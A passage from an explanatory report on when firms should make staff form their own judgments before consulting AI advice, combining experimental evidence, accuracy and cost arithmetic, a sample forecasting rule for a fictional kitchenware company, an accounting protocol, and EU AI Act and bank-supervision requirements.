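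However, the experiment was a fairly weak test of thinking through outcomes. The other firms answered the same question about lowest and highest outcomes after their forecast instead of before it, so the experiment tested only the order of the two questions. It included 2,480 forecasts, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the share within 10% runs from about 3.7 points worse to 2.5 points better, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the dashboard's. Firms also didn't have to explain how sales could fall to the lowest figure. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the result appears to rule out a failure to consider enough outcomes as the cause of bad forecasts, but firms can answer a question about extremes and still choose extremes that are too mild. A premortem might lead to wider ranges because it makes people describe causes, but this experiment did not test one.

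The ranges were useful even though they were too narrow. Firms that gave wider ranges later made larger errors, so they had some idea of how uncertain their sales were. A company could use its own records to work out how much to widen its managers' ranges.

Average optimism accounted for only about 3% of the firms' squared forecast error, so lowering every forecast by the same percentage would have removed little of it. Among firms that made at least eight forecasts, the most optimistic tenth overestimated by 51% or more on average, but the most pessimistic tenth underestimated by 37% or more. A premortem that looks only for bad news might push a pessimistic manager's forecast even further below actual sales. She should also imagine that the grinder sold out in four months and ask why, since running out of stock costs the company money as well.

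### Asking the AI for the objections

An AI model can quickly list many ways a product launch could fail, and may include failures at other companies that nobody on the team has heard of. But the list won't include facts the AI hasn't been given, such as that the retailer is having second thoughts, and people who start from it may stop looking for what is missing. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who received AI-written event plans overlooked missing steps. The team should therefore write its own list first. The manager can then get the AI's independent forecast before showing it the plan and asking how the plan could fail.

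A recent medical experiment gives some reason for caution about advice on what to avoid. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI estimated the risk of death from the records of similar patients and gave each physician one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one randomly chosen case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that case.

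| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw Options to Avoid did significantly worse than those who saw a recommendation, even though the recommendations were often bad. The researchers had expected a warning about a treatment to make physicians second-guess themselves and look at the patient more carefully. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without AI, so the experiment doesn't prove that the warnings did harm.

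Physicians given a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen a single recommendation. A list of treatments to avoid gave physicians less guidance, and 23 participants said they would rather be told what to do than what to avoid. Some warnings were also wrong, and these seem to have driven physicians away from good treatments. When the advice was poor, physicians chose the treatments it warned against 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for physicians without AI.

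Sivaraman and colleagues did not test a premortem. Their AI named treatments to avoid, but not in response to a plan the physician had already made, and the physicians did not record a decision before seeing its advice. A detailed objection to the manager's own plan might work better. Instead of asking the AI which launch plans to avoid, she could ask what would have to happen for an order of 45,000 to leave 25,000 grinders unsold, and how she could find out before Friday whether that is likely. If the AI answers that the retailer might not restore the shelf space, she can call the retailer, but if it answers that consumer tastes might change, she has nothing to check and little reason to cut the order.

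## When an extra step improves the final decision

A step that makes the manager more sceptical of the AI will save her from some bad advice and cost her some good advice. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch the coffee grinder at all, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger. If she always keeps an answer that the AI agrees with, then

accuracy = both right + (only the AI right × rate of switching) + (only the person right × rate of holding firm)

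"Both right" is the share of decisions that she and the AI each get right at first. The rate of switching is how often she adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right. The rate of holding firm is how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right.

### How often people switch

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give the best estimates of these rates in *Beyond AI advice*. They reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, who diagnosed skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotted deepfake videos and false headlines, classified online reviews and predicted which offenders would be rearrested. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People adopted the right advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time.

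The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so both the AI and the person were right in about 56%. For 1,000 decisions, that gives roughly the following.

| Who is right at first | Decisions | Right after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 560 |
| Only the AI | 210 | 71 |
| Only the person | 130 | 104 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 735 |

The advice helped, since people would have got about 690 right without the AI, but they would have got 770 right by accepting every answer it gave.

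Now suppose a firm introduces a rule that makes people more resistant to advice. It lowers the rate at which they switch to wrong answers, which helps in 13% of cases, and the rate at which they switch to right ones, which hurts in 21%. The change in accuracy is

13% × (fall in wrong switching) − 21% × (fall in right switching)

The extra step improves decisions overall only if it cuts the rate of wrong switching by more than about 1.6 times (21 ÷ 13) as many percentage points as it cuts the rate of right switching. For example, a rule that halves wrong switching from 20% to 10% prevents 13 wrong decisions in 1,000. If it also lowers right switching from 34% to 30%, it loses about 8 correct ones and is still worth having. If right switching falls to 24%, it loses 21 and does more harm than good.

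People in these datasets lost far more accuracy by ignoring the AI's right advice than by following its wrong advice, so even a perfect version of such a rule would help little. If people never switched to a wrong answer and adopted right advice as often as before, accuracy would rise by 2.6 percentage points (13% × 0.20). If they adopted all the right advice and handled wrong advice as before, it would rise by almost 14 points.

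The arithmetic assumes all mistakes are equally expensive, which they seldom are in business. If the mistakes the rule prevents cost three times as much as the ones it causes, the required ratio falls from 1.6 to about 0.5. A firm that would go bankrupt after one failed launch can reasonably accept a rule that makes it miss some good products.

A firm's own staff may not switch at these rates. Berger and colleagues observed the same people with and without advice in six of the datasets, but had to infer switching in the other four by comparing separate groups. In three datasets, people recorded an answer immediately before they saw the AI's, so the reluctance to switch may partly reflect commitment to that answer. The AI advisors were also old, and included a simple statistical model of word counts and ChatGPT 3.5.

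People seem readier to switch with newer AI advisors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs and switched 68% of the time on average. They switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. If wrong switching were that common in a firm and the AI wrongly disagreed with staff in 13% of cases, a rule that prevented every wrong switch could add about 10 points instead of 2.6.

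The experiment closest to a commercial decision again found people ignoring too much good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The AI advisor was right about 75% of the cars. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. Overriding the AI therefore introduced a mistake more than twice as often as it corrected one. These figures can't go straight into the formula because participants didn't record a judgment before seeing the advice.

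Mishra and colleagues also tried to help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, some saw explanations, and some saw both. Compared with people who saw only the overall verdict, those who saw everything followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were also more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%), but the gain was almost exactly what they would have got by agreeing with the AI more often, which helped only because the AI was usually right.

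### Letting a second person settle disagreements

In a hybrid confirmation tree, the manager and the AI each decide separately whether to launch the grinder. If they agree, the firm goes with that answer. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides, so no one has to judge the AI's advice.

*Beyond AI advice* and an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), both derive how accurate this is. Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent. The final decision is right if the manager and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

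accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, this gives

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%

which is better than either the people or the AI could do alone. The manager and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so the firm needs an average of 1.38 people per decision. A majority vote among people, with a third person called in only if the first two disagree, would need 2.42 people and be right 78.4% of the time.

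The tree overrules the AI only when both people independently reject its answer. It therefore beats the AI alone if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is, which happens when

a < p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, the firm would make fewer mistakes by always following the AI.

In practice, people tend to make the same mistakes, and this lowers the limit. In the earlier paper's tests on six datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

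A firm that wants a person to make the final decision has more reason to compare the tree with ordinary AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, the tree was ahead in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and pooling them gave a gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (One passage in the paper gives the lower figure as 22%, but its table of costs shows 20%.)

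The gain comes entirely from cases where the AI was right. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people who saw its advice adopted it. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. People often make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so a second opinion is less reliable on them. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice.

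A firm can use these rates to work out when the tree is the better choice. Compared with giving the manager advice, the tree gains 37 points of accuracy in disagreements where the AI is right (71 minus 34) and loses 33 points where the AI is wrong (80 minus 47). The tree is therefore more accurate if the AI is right in more than 47% of disagreements, which is 33 ÷ (37 + 33). In the ten datasets, the AI was right in about 62%. That share may be well below 47% for a product where the manager knows something important that neither the AI nor the second person knows, and the firm should then let her decide or make sure that everyone gets the information first.

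The choice of tiebreaker also matters. Berger and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. A tiebreaker from the best group made the final decision 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice, while one from the worst group made it 1 to 3.3 points less accurate. A firm could therefore let junior staff make the first judgment and save its best forecaster for disagreements. However, adding a second person helps little when people are barely more accurate than chance. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people on their own were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. In three versions of that task, people who saw the AI's answer with its stated accuracy or an explanation did better than the tree.

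The firm can also adjust the tree to avoid the more expensive kind of mistake. If the AI estimates the probability that the grinder will break even, the firm decides how high that probability must be to count as a vote to launch. A threshold of 50% treats both mistakes alike. With a threshold of 80%, the AI will vote against most products, so a product will usually need both people's support.

All of these results come from simulations that paired answers people had already given separately. Nobody in the datasets acted as a tiebreaker, and none of the decisions came from a company. A real tiebreaker may know she was called in because of a disagreement, and may guess which answer came from her colleague. That could make her more careful, or make her side with the colleague. The tree also works only for choices between two options, so a company could use it to decide whether to order more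 than 40,000 grinders, but not to forecast sales.

### As the models get better

If people and the AI make errors independently, the ratio that a resistance rule must exceed depends only on how accurate each is. The table assumes that people are right 70% of the time and respond to advice at the rates in *Beyond AI advice*.

| AI's accuracy | Only AI right | Only person right | Required ratio | Person with AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
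|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 21% | 1.0 | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 24% | 14% | 1.7 | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 27% | 7% | 3.9 | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 8.1 | 79.0% | 88.9% |

When the AI is no better than the staff, a rule that makes people more resistant to its advice only has to stop more wrong switches than right ones. When the AI is right 95% of the time, wrong switching has to fall by at least eight times as many points as right switching. None of the experiments on forcing steps suggests that a rule can be that selective. The figures in the last two columns also fall further behind those for the AI alone as the AI improves. In reality, people would probably trust a better AI more, which would narrow the gap.

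AI forecasting has improved quickly enough to make this a practical problem. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said people were still ahead but projected that AI would overtake its community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

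The same may not hold for a company's own forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July comparison used superforecasters' results from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models kept improving. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Many of the benchmark's questions also come with a market price that already reflects what other people expect. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, AI or human, had reliably beaten the price they received. The kitchenware company has no market price for its own grinder sales, so the AI would have to forecast without one.

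A product launch also raises the conditional question of how many grinders will sell at a given price and with a given amount of shelf space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year before the post that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

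The closest evidence on product sales is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which studied 30 US technology projects while they were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could yet know the results. The researchers had AI models predict which project in each pair would raise more and compared the models with two groups of people. Neither the combined judgments of a crowd nor teams of people and AI beat the best single model. This is strong evidence against adding human steps by default, but the researchers could identify the best model only after the projects had finished, whereas a company has to choose its model beforehand. A company's managers may also know more about their own product than an outsider knows about a Kickstarter project.

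A rule that makes staff more resistant to AI advice can improve decisions that depend on such knowledge. Suppose the manager is right about 80% of the products whose retailers she has spoken to, and the AI is right about only 60% of them. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right in 12% of these cases and only the manager in 32%. The rule can then improve her final decisions even if it reduces her rate of switching to correct advice by more than twice as many percentage points as her rate of switching to wrong advice.

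An AI's own uncertainty may help a firm find the decisions where it needs people most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but did not significantly raise it on the others. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not, so asking for their own answers first would have been better. Relying on the AI's uncertainty will miss the questions on which it is confidently wrong, which is a serious gap given how overconfident the models in Sun and colleagues' experiment were.

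A step can also help without making anyone more resistant to advice. If talking to the sales lead raises the manager's own accuracy from 70% to 75%, and the AI's stays at 80%, her accuracy after advice rises from 75.4% to 78.8% at the switching rates above. If she also gives the AI the new facts and its accuracy rises to 85%, her accuracy after advice reaches 80.0%. In this example, even a rule that stopped every wrong switch would add only 2.8 points. As models improve, the strongest reason for peer discussion is therefore that staff can learn facts the AI doesn't have.

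### What the step costs

A step is worth taking if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the step itself. The stakes are how much worse off the firm is if it decides wrongly instead of rightly, which is usually less than the full value of the order. The break-even point is

minimum stakes = (cost of staff time + cost of delay) ÷ gain in accuracy

The table applies this to four steps. None of the studies measured wages or delays, so the costs are assumptions, with staff time valued at $90 an hour. The one-point gain from writing down a judgment is also an assumption. The 3.4-point gain from discussion comes from the example above, and the tree's 4.45-point gain over AI advice comes from Berger and colleagues.

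| Step | Average cost | Gain in accuracy | Minimum stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager spends 10 minutes recording her judgment | $15 | 1 point | $1,500 |
| Four people talk for an hour | $360 | 3.4 points | $10,600 |
| Tiebreaker spends two hours on 34% of decisions | $61 | 4.45 points | $1,400 |
| The same, with each tiebreak causing a $1,000 delay | $401 | 4.45 points | $9,000 |

The tree costs less than the meeting because most decisions don't reach the tiebreaker. As the last row shows, delay can easily matter more than wages, so a firm should have a tiebreaker available in advance.

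The cost of staff time hardly matters for the grinder order. A bad order that left 25,000 grinders unsold, at a loss of $20 each, would cost the company $500,000, so a gain in accuracy of less than a tenth of a percentage point would cover the cost of an hour's discussion. But if the discussion makes the company miss Friday's deadline and lose $50,000 in sales, it has to improve accuracy by 10 points, which is more than any step in the table achieves. For a small reorder with $300 at stake, even the ten-minute record would have to improve accuracy by 5 points to pay for itself.

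A numerical forecast needs a slightly different calculation, because the size of the miss matters. If each grinder too many or too few costs the company $10, a step that reduces the average miss by 1,000 grinders saves about $10,000, which the company can compare with the cost of the step.

The cost of recording a judgment depends largely on how much research the firm expects beforehand. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that an AI model can do a week of his research in half an hour. At $90 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $3,600, so if a week of unaided research improved accuracy by one percentage point, it would be worthwhile only with at least $360,000 at stake. Spending ten minutes writing down what the manager already knows, such as the retailer's cut in shelf space, would cost $15 at the same rate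 and may provide most of the benefit.

High stakes don't justify a step that might make decisions worse, because they multiply the harm as well as the benefit. If a rule lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, it costs the company an average of $10,000 on every decision with $500,000 at stake. Everett and colleagues' trial with doctors suggests that an extra step can lower professionals' accuracy. For its largest decisions, a company should therefore care much more about whether a step improves accuracy than about the hour it takes.

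## Writing the rule: scope, records, exceptions and legal duties

The break-even calculation gives a firm a minimum stake for its rule, but decisions with the same stakes can still need different treatment. The kitchenware company can correct a bad forecast fairly cheaply if it can cancel half an order after a month, but not if the factory makes all the grinders at once. The speed of feedback also matters. A manager who reorders coffee filters every week soon learns whether she ordered too many, but she won't know for a year whether she was right about the grinder.

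The company might match steps to decisions as follows. (The amounts are fictional.)

| Decision | If it goes wrong | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly reorder of coffee filters | Loses $300 and finds out within weeks | None |
| First batch of a new kettle | Loses $30,000 but can change the next batch | Manager records her own forecast |
| Full factory order for the grinder | Loses $500,000 and can't undo the order | Own forecast, peer discussion and premortem |
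| Launching or cancelling the grinder | Loses the investment or a profitable product | Manager and AI judge separately; a second person settles disagreements |

The choice of step should also depend on what the decision is likely to lack. Peer discussion is most useful when colleagues know things that the manager and the AI don't, and a premortem is most useful when everyone involved already likes the plan. If the AI is much more accurate than the staff and they have no information of their own, the company may be better off without a rule.

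### A sample rule for new products

The following rule is an illustration, and nobody has tested it in this form.

1. This rule covers any sales forecast that the company will use to set a factory order, if a bad forecast could cost more than $20,000. It applies whatever the manager asks the AI model for.
2. Before seeing an AI forecast, the product manager records her own forecast, a 90% range, her reasons and what would change her mind. If she has already seen an AI forecast, she notes this, and a colleague who hasn't seen it records a forecast as well.
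3. If the company can't reduce or cancel the order later, the sales lead, the supply manager and someone from another product team also record private forecasts. The group exchanges reasons, then imagines that the product failed and that it sold out early, and lists causes for each. Everyone then revises privately.
4. The manager gives the AI model all the relevant facts but nobody's forecast. Once she has saved its answer, she can show it the team's forecasts and ask for criticism.
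5. If the AI's forecast is more than 25% above or below the manager's latest one, she writes down the likely reason before she decides. The final forecast is hers.
6. The head of planning can waive clause 3 if the delay would cost too much. He records why, tells everyone who relies on the forecast, and limits the first order to half of it.
7. A planning analyst keeps every forecast, the AI's answer and the name of the model, and adds actual sales a year after launch. The manager's boss sees her final forecast and reasons but not her first forecast. Nobody uses the change between the two to judge her performance.
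8. The rule expires after two years unless the company renews it.

The threshold in clause 1 applies to the possible loss, which is usually much smaller than the value of the order. The $20,000 threshold is about twice the stakes at which an hour's discussion paid for itself in the earlier example. The clause's second sentence covers a manager who asks the AI only for the size of the market and works out the sales forecast herself.

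Clause 2 has to allow for accidents, because search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers that nobody asked for. Without that allowance, a manager who looked up last year's grinder sales might break the rule by mistake and then have a reason to hide it.

The people in clause 3 are chosen for what they know, regardless of rank. They include someone from another product team because the grinder team may share the same optimism. The rule also includes an early sell-out for managers who are already too pessimistic.

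Clause 4 keeps the AI's forecast independent, which instructions to the AI apparently failed to do in Everett and colleagues' trial.

Clause 5 requires the manager to investigate a large disagreement but gives neither forecast automatic priority. Suppose she has revised her forecast to 45,000 after the discussion and the AI's is 60,000, which is 33% higher. She might find that the AI assumed a launch in time for Christmas, when the factory can't deliver until January. If she corrects this and the AI's new forecast is 52,000, the gap falls to 16% and she can decide. A company with enough past forecasts could instead calculate how much weight to give the manager's forecast and the AI's. It should also check a few cases where the two agree, since both can be wrong.

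For the decision to launch or cancel, the company could replace clause 5 with a tiebreaker who has seen neither the manager's answer nor the AI's. Based on Berger and colleagues' figures, this is more accurate than giving the manager the AI's advice, provided the AI is right in at least about half of the disagreements.

The waiver in clause 6 is borrowed from US bank supervision. Banks generally test a model before using it, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows earlier use for an urgent business need. The bank should then inform the people affected and consider controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. In the grinder example, the head of planning would waive the discussion if holding it meant missing Friday's deadline and losing $50,000 in sales. The manager can't grant the waiver herself, because she is the one in a hurry. Nobody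 can waive clause 2, which takes about ten minutes.

Clause 7 responds to Almog's finding that freelancers took less good advice when a recruiter could see them change their answers. The planning analyst, who has no say over the manager's pay, can ask why her range narrowed so much after she saw the AI's answer. Some pressure will remain because colleagues in the discussion will know roughly what she forecast. Clause 8 is there because a rule that suits this year's AI models may do more harm than good with better ones.

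### The Adaptive Collaboration Protocol for accountants

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, preprint, November 2026) proposes a more detailed, four-stage procedure called the Adaptive Collaboration Protocol. One of its examples is an auditor judging whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business.

In the first, the auditor records her own conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence level from 0 to 100%. The software hides the AI's answer until she has done so.

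The second stage is the source-linked AI output. The AI proposes a conclusion, gives the claims that support it, and shows where in the client's files the auditor can check each claim. It also lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and anything that would change its recommendation. It doesn't have to give a numerical confidence, and the software can't label one "calibrated" unless it has been independently tested. This precaution is sensible because people in Sun and colleagues' experiment became more overconfident when they saw how confident the model was.

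In the third step, verification, the auditor rates her agreement with the AI from 1 to 7, notes any evidence that only one of them used, and explains where her reasoning differs from the AI's. In one version of the protocol, she can then challenge the AI and record its reply.

In the fourth stage, a qualified accountant documents and signs her conclusion. The record includes her first estimate, the AI's output and her answers from the verification stage. For each claim she found doubtful or unsupported, she must record whether she resolved the problem, accepted the claim (and why), or is withholding a decision.

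The option to withhold a decision is valuable because people with AI advice rarely declined to answer in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues illustrate this option with a fictional loan portfolio of 1,000,000, a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on default, which gives an expected loss of 12,000. This figure is recorded, but no conclusion is drawn about how much money to set aside, because nobody has yet established that the forward-looking scenarios behind the figure are adequate. A sales manager could similarly record the AI's figure of 60,000 and decline to forecast until the retailer confirms the shelf space.

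The protocol also separates tasks that the AI might lead from tasks that people should lead. Extracting loan balances from a file has fixed criteria, so someone can check the result. Deciding whether a client's email is credible evidence of new financing requires judgment. Before a firm even tests an arrangement where the AI leads, Huang and colleagues want it to document five conditions:

- The criteria and main assumptions are fixed.
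- The AI has authorised access to the sources it needs.
- The particular version of the AI has passed local tests.
- Someone can check its sources and calculations independently.
- A named reviewer can deal with exceptions.

If nobody knows whether a condition holds, the firm treats it as unmet.

Sorting tasks this way is harder than it looks. Two coders gave the same answer on 18 of 20 invented cases, but they agreed that the work was clearly one type or the other in only 12. Huang and colleagues would split mixed tasks where possible and leave those that can't be split to people. A company that limits its rule to "matters of judgment" will probably face similar borderline cases, and may find a dollar threshold easier to apply.

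Huang and colleagues also show why the auditor has to open the AI's sources, since a link can lead to a page that contains the right number but doesn't support the claim. They took 18 figures from three banks' annual reports and used a keyword search, without an AI model, to find the page each figure came from among 1,406 pages. The right page came first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. Requiring the page to also contain the right period and unit didn't improve the results. One search was for a £36 million allowance that Barclays had made for possible losses on certain mortgages. The top result gave £36 million as the mortgage total in a different table, where the entry for the mortgages in question was £7 million.

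There is no evidence yet that the protocol improves judgment, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They used invented data to test software that checks whether the steps happened in the right order and the records were complete. The software gave the intended result in every test, but it accepted one deliberately flawed record whose written claim contradicted its data fields. Software can confirm that a manager entered a forecast before seeing the AI's answer, but not whether she thought about it.

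Huang and colleagues also warn that a mistaken first estimate may itself become an anchor, and that people may treat the verification as a formality or reject good advice. They outline a future experiment on the verification stage, but it wouldn't show whether the first estimate helps, because every participant would record one.

### What firms and advisers propose

Most published advice for companies is about what employees do after the AI has answered. *Building a Context Aware AI Policy* (2026), by the US law firm KJK, advises companies to put a named person in charge of reviewing AI-assisted work, set a standard for the review, and require it before anyone outside the company sees the work. It also advises them to decide who can approve a tool, a use or an exception.

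In *Why Companies Should Consider Requiring Internal Disclosure of AI Use*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2026) suggest that employees identify the AI-generated parts of a document when these make up a substantial portion of it, particularly if the document may influence a decision and mistakes would matter. They note that many organisations make employees review AI output for accuracy but let them circulate it without mentioning the AI. Some companies already require disclosure to a supervisor, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI Usage Policies Revisited* (2025).

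Accuracy checks and disclosure solve different problems from a rule that staff must think first. An accuracy check would find a wrong figure for last year's sales, but nobody can check the AI's forecast of 60,000 until the grinder has been on sale for a year. With disclosure, the boss would know that the forecast came from an AI, but not what the manager would have forecast alone. Disclosure could still help in a meeting, because four people who disclose that they all asked the same model are less likely to treat their agreement as strong evidence.

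Chandrasekhar and colleagues argue that disclosure can make AI use seem normal and help supervisors judge the work. But judging by the freelancers Almog studied, employees who have to disclose AI advice may use less of it, even when it is good. Whether that happens probably depends on what managers do with the information.

In *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Lubnina reports that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend AI-free days, which they compare to school tests without a calculator. In an internal survey, almost 90% of managers blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI answers, and more than half worried about the development of young employees. Lubnina adds that there is no convincing scientific evidence yet that constant contact with AI makes the brain deteriorate.

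AI-free days may help people keep their skills, but they are a poor substitute for recording a judgment on each decision. Practising without AI gave Vicente and Matute's participants no detectable protection against wrong AI recommendations. If the grinder order is due on an AI-free day, the manager also loses advice that might have been good.

The "10-80-10" rule, which Lubnina attributes to Ryan Deiss, the founder of the marketing company DigitalMarketer, is closer to pre-commitment. People first think a little themselves, then the AI does most of the work, and people evaluate the result. Lubnina points out that companies would still have to learn how to monitor this. If a manager thinks for five minutes but writes nothing down, there is no record of an independent forecast to compare with the AI's.

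Nobody seems to have surveyed how many companies require staff to think before they consult an AI. Such rules are probably much rarer than accuracy checks. Tamisier-Fayard, Evgeniou and Fayard (2026) write in *How to Use AI Without Eroding Critical Thinking* that many companies still build AI into their work uncritically, though most say they value employees who question assumptions.

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published support material on auditors' overreliance on technology. Huang and colleagues use it as background but do not present it as an endorsement of their protocol.

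### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's human oversight provisions do not require anyone to form a judgment before seeing an AI's advice. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An AI model that ranks the kitchenware company's job applicants would probably be covered, while one that forecasts grinder sales would normally fall outside these areas.

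Article 14 is mainly about how providers, the companies that supply AI systems, design those systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

The simulator trial with the false fire alert showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

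For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This resembles the second opinion in a hybrid confirmation tree, except that both people check an answer the AI has already given.

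Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A company may therefore adopt a human-first rule if it is compatible with the instructions. If a provider's instructions required human-first order, deployers would presumably have to follow it, but only because the provider chose to require it.

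A record of first judgments could also help a company show that its oversight is real. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that offer an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A dated record of what a recruiter thought of an applicant, what the AI recommended and why she overruled it would be much better evidence. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A company that wants to compare forecasts with a year of sales must keep its own records for longer.

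An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softens a separate training duty, requiring companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

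### "Effective challenge" in bank supervision

US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis of a bank's models by objective experts who can get the models changed. Many discussions of the term still refer to SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced in April 2026.

The current guidance does not require people to form their own judgment before seeing AI advice either. Effective challenge applies to the model itself, from its development to its use. For example, experts might test a bank's model of loan defaults before loan officers start using it, but the officers would not have to record their own estimates before seeing the model's. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

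It also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks on their own, because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore does not cover a banker who asks a chatbot for a forecast, although the agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about both kinds of AI.

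The guidance is for banks, but its description of a good challenger is useful to any company choosing a tiebreaker or a forecast reviewer. That person needs relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. A junior analyst on the grinder team might have the expertise, but she may want the launch to go ahead and probably can't stop the order. The head of another product line may be a better choice, as long as she knows enough about kitchenware to find the mistake.

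## Whether people follow such rules and whether outcomes improve

The sample rule tells the manager to record her own sales forecast before she sees the AI's. But she could first ask an AI model on her phone, get 60,000, and enter 57,000 as her own forecast. The software would show that she followed the rule. The company would then be worse off than with no rule, because 57,000 and 60,000 would look like independent forecasts that agree, giving her boss a reason to accept too narrow a range.

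### Following the rule without thinking

Staff can get around the rule in ways other than consulting the AI privately. If the company uses a spreadsheet instead of software that hides the AI's answer, a manager can fill in her "first" forecast after seeing that answer. A team that has done ten premortems can copy the causes of failure from the previous one. Staff can also do the whole job in a tool the company hasn't approved and open the form only once they have a final number.

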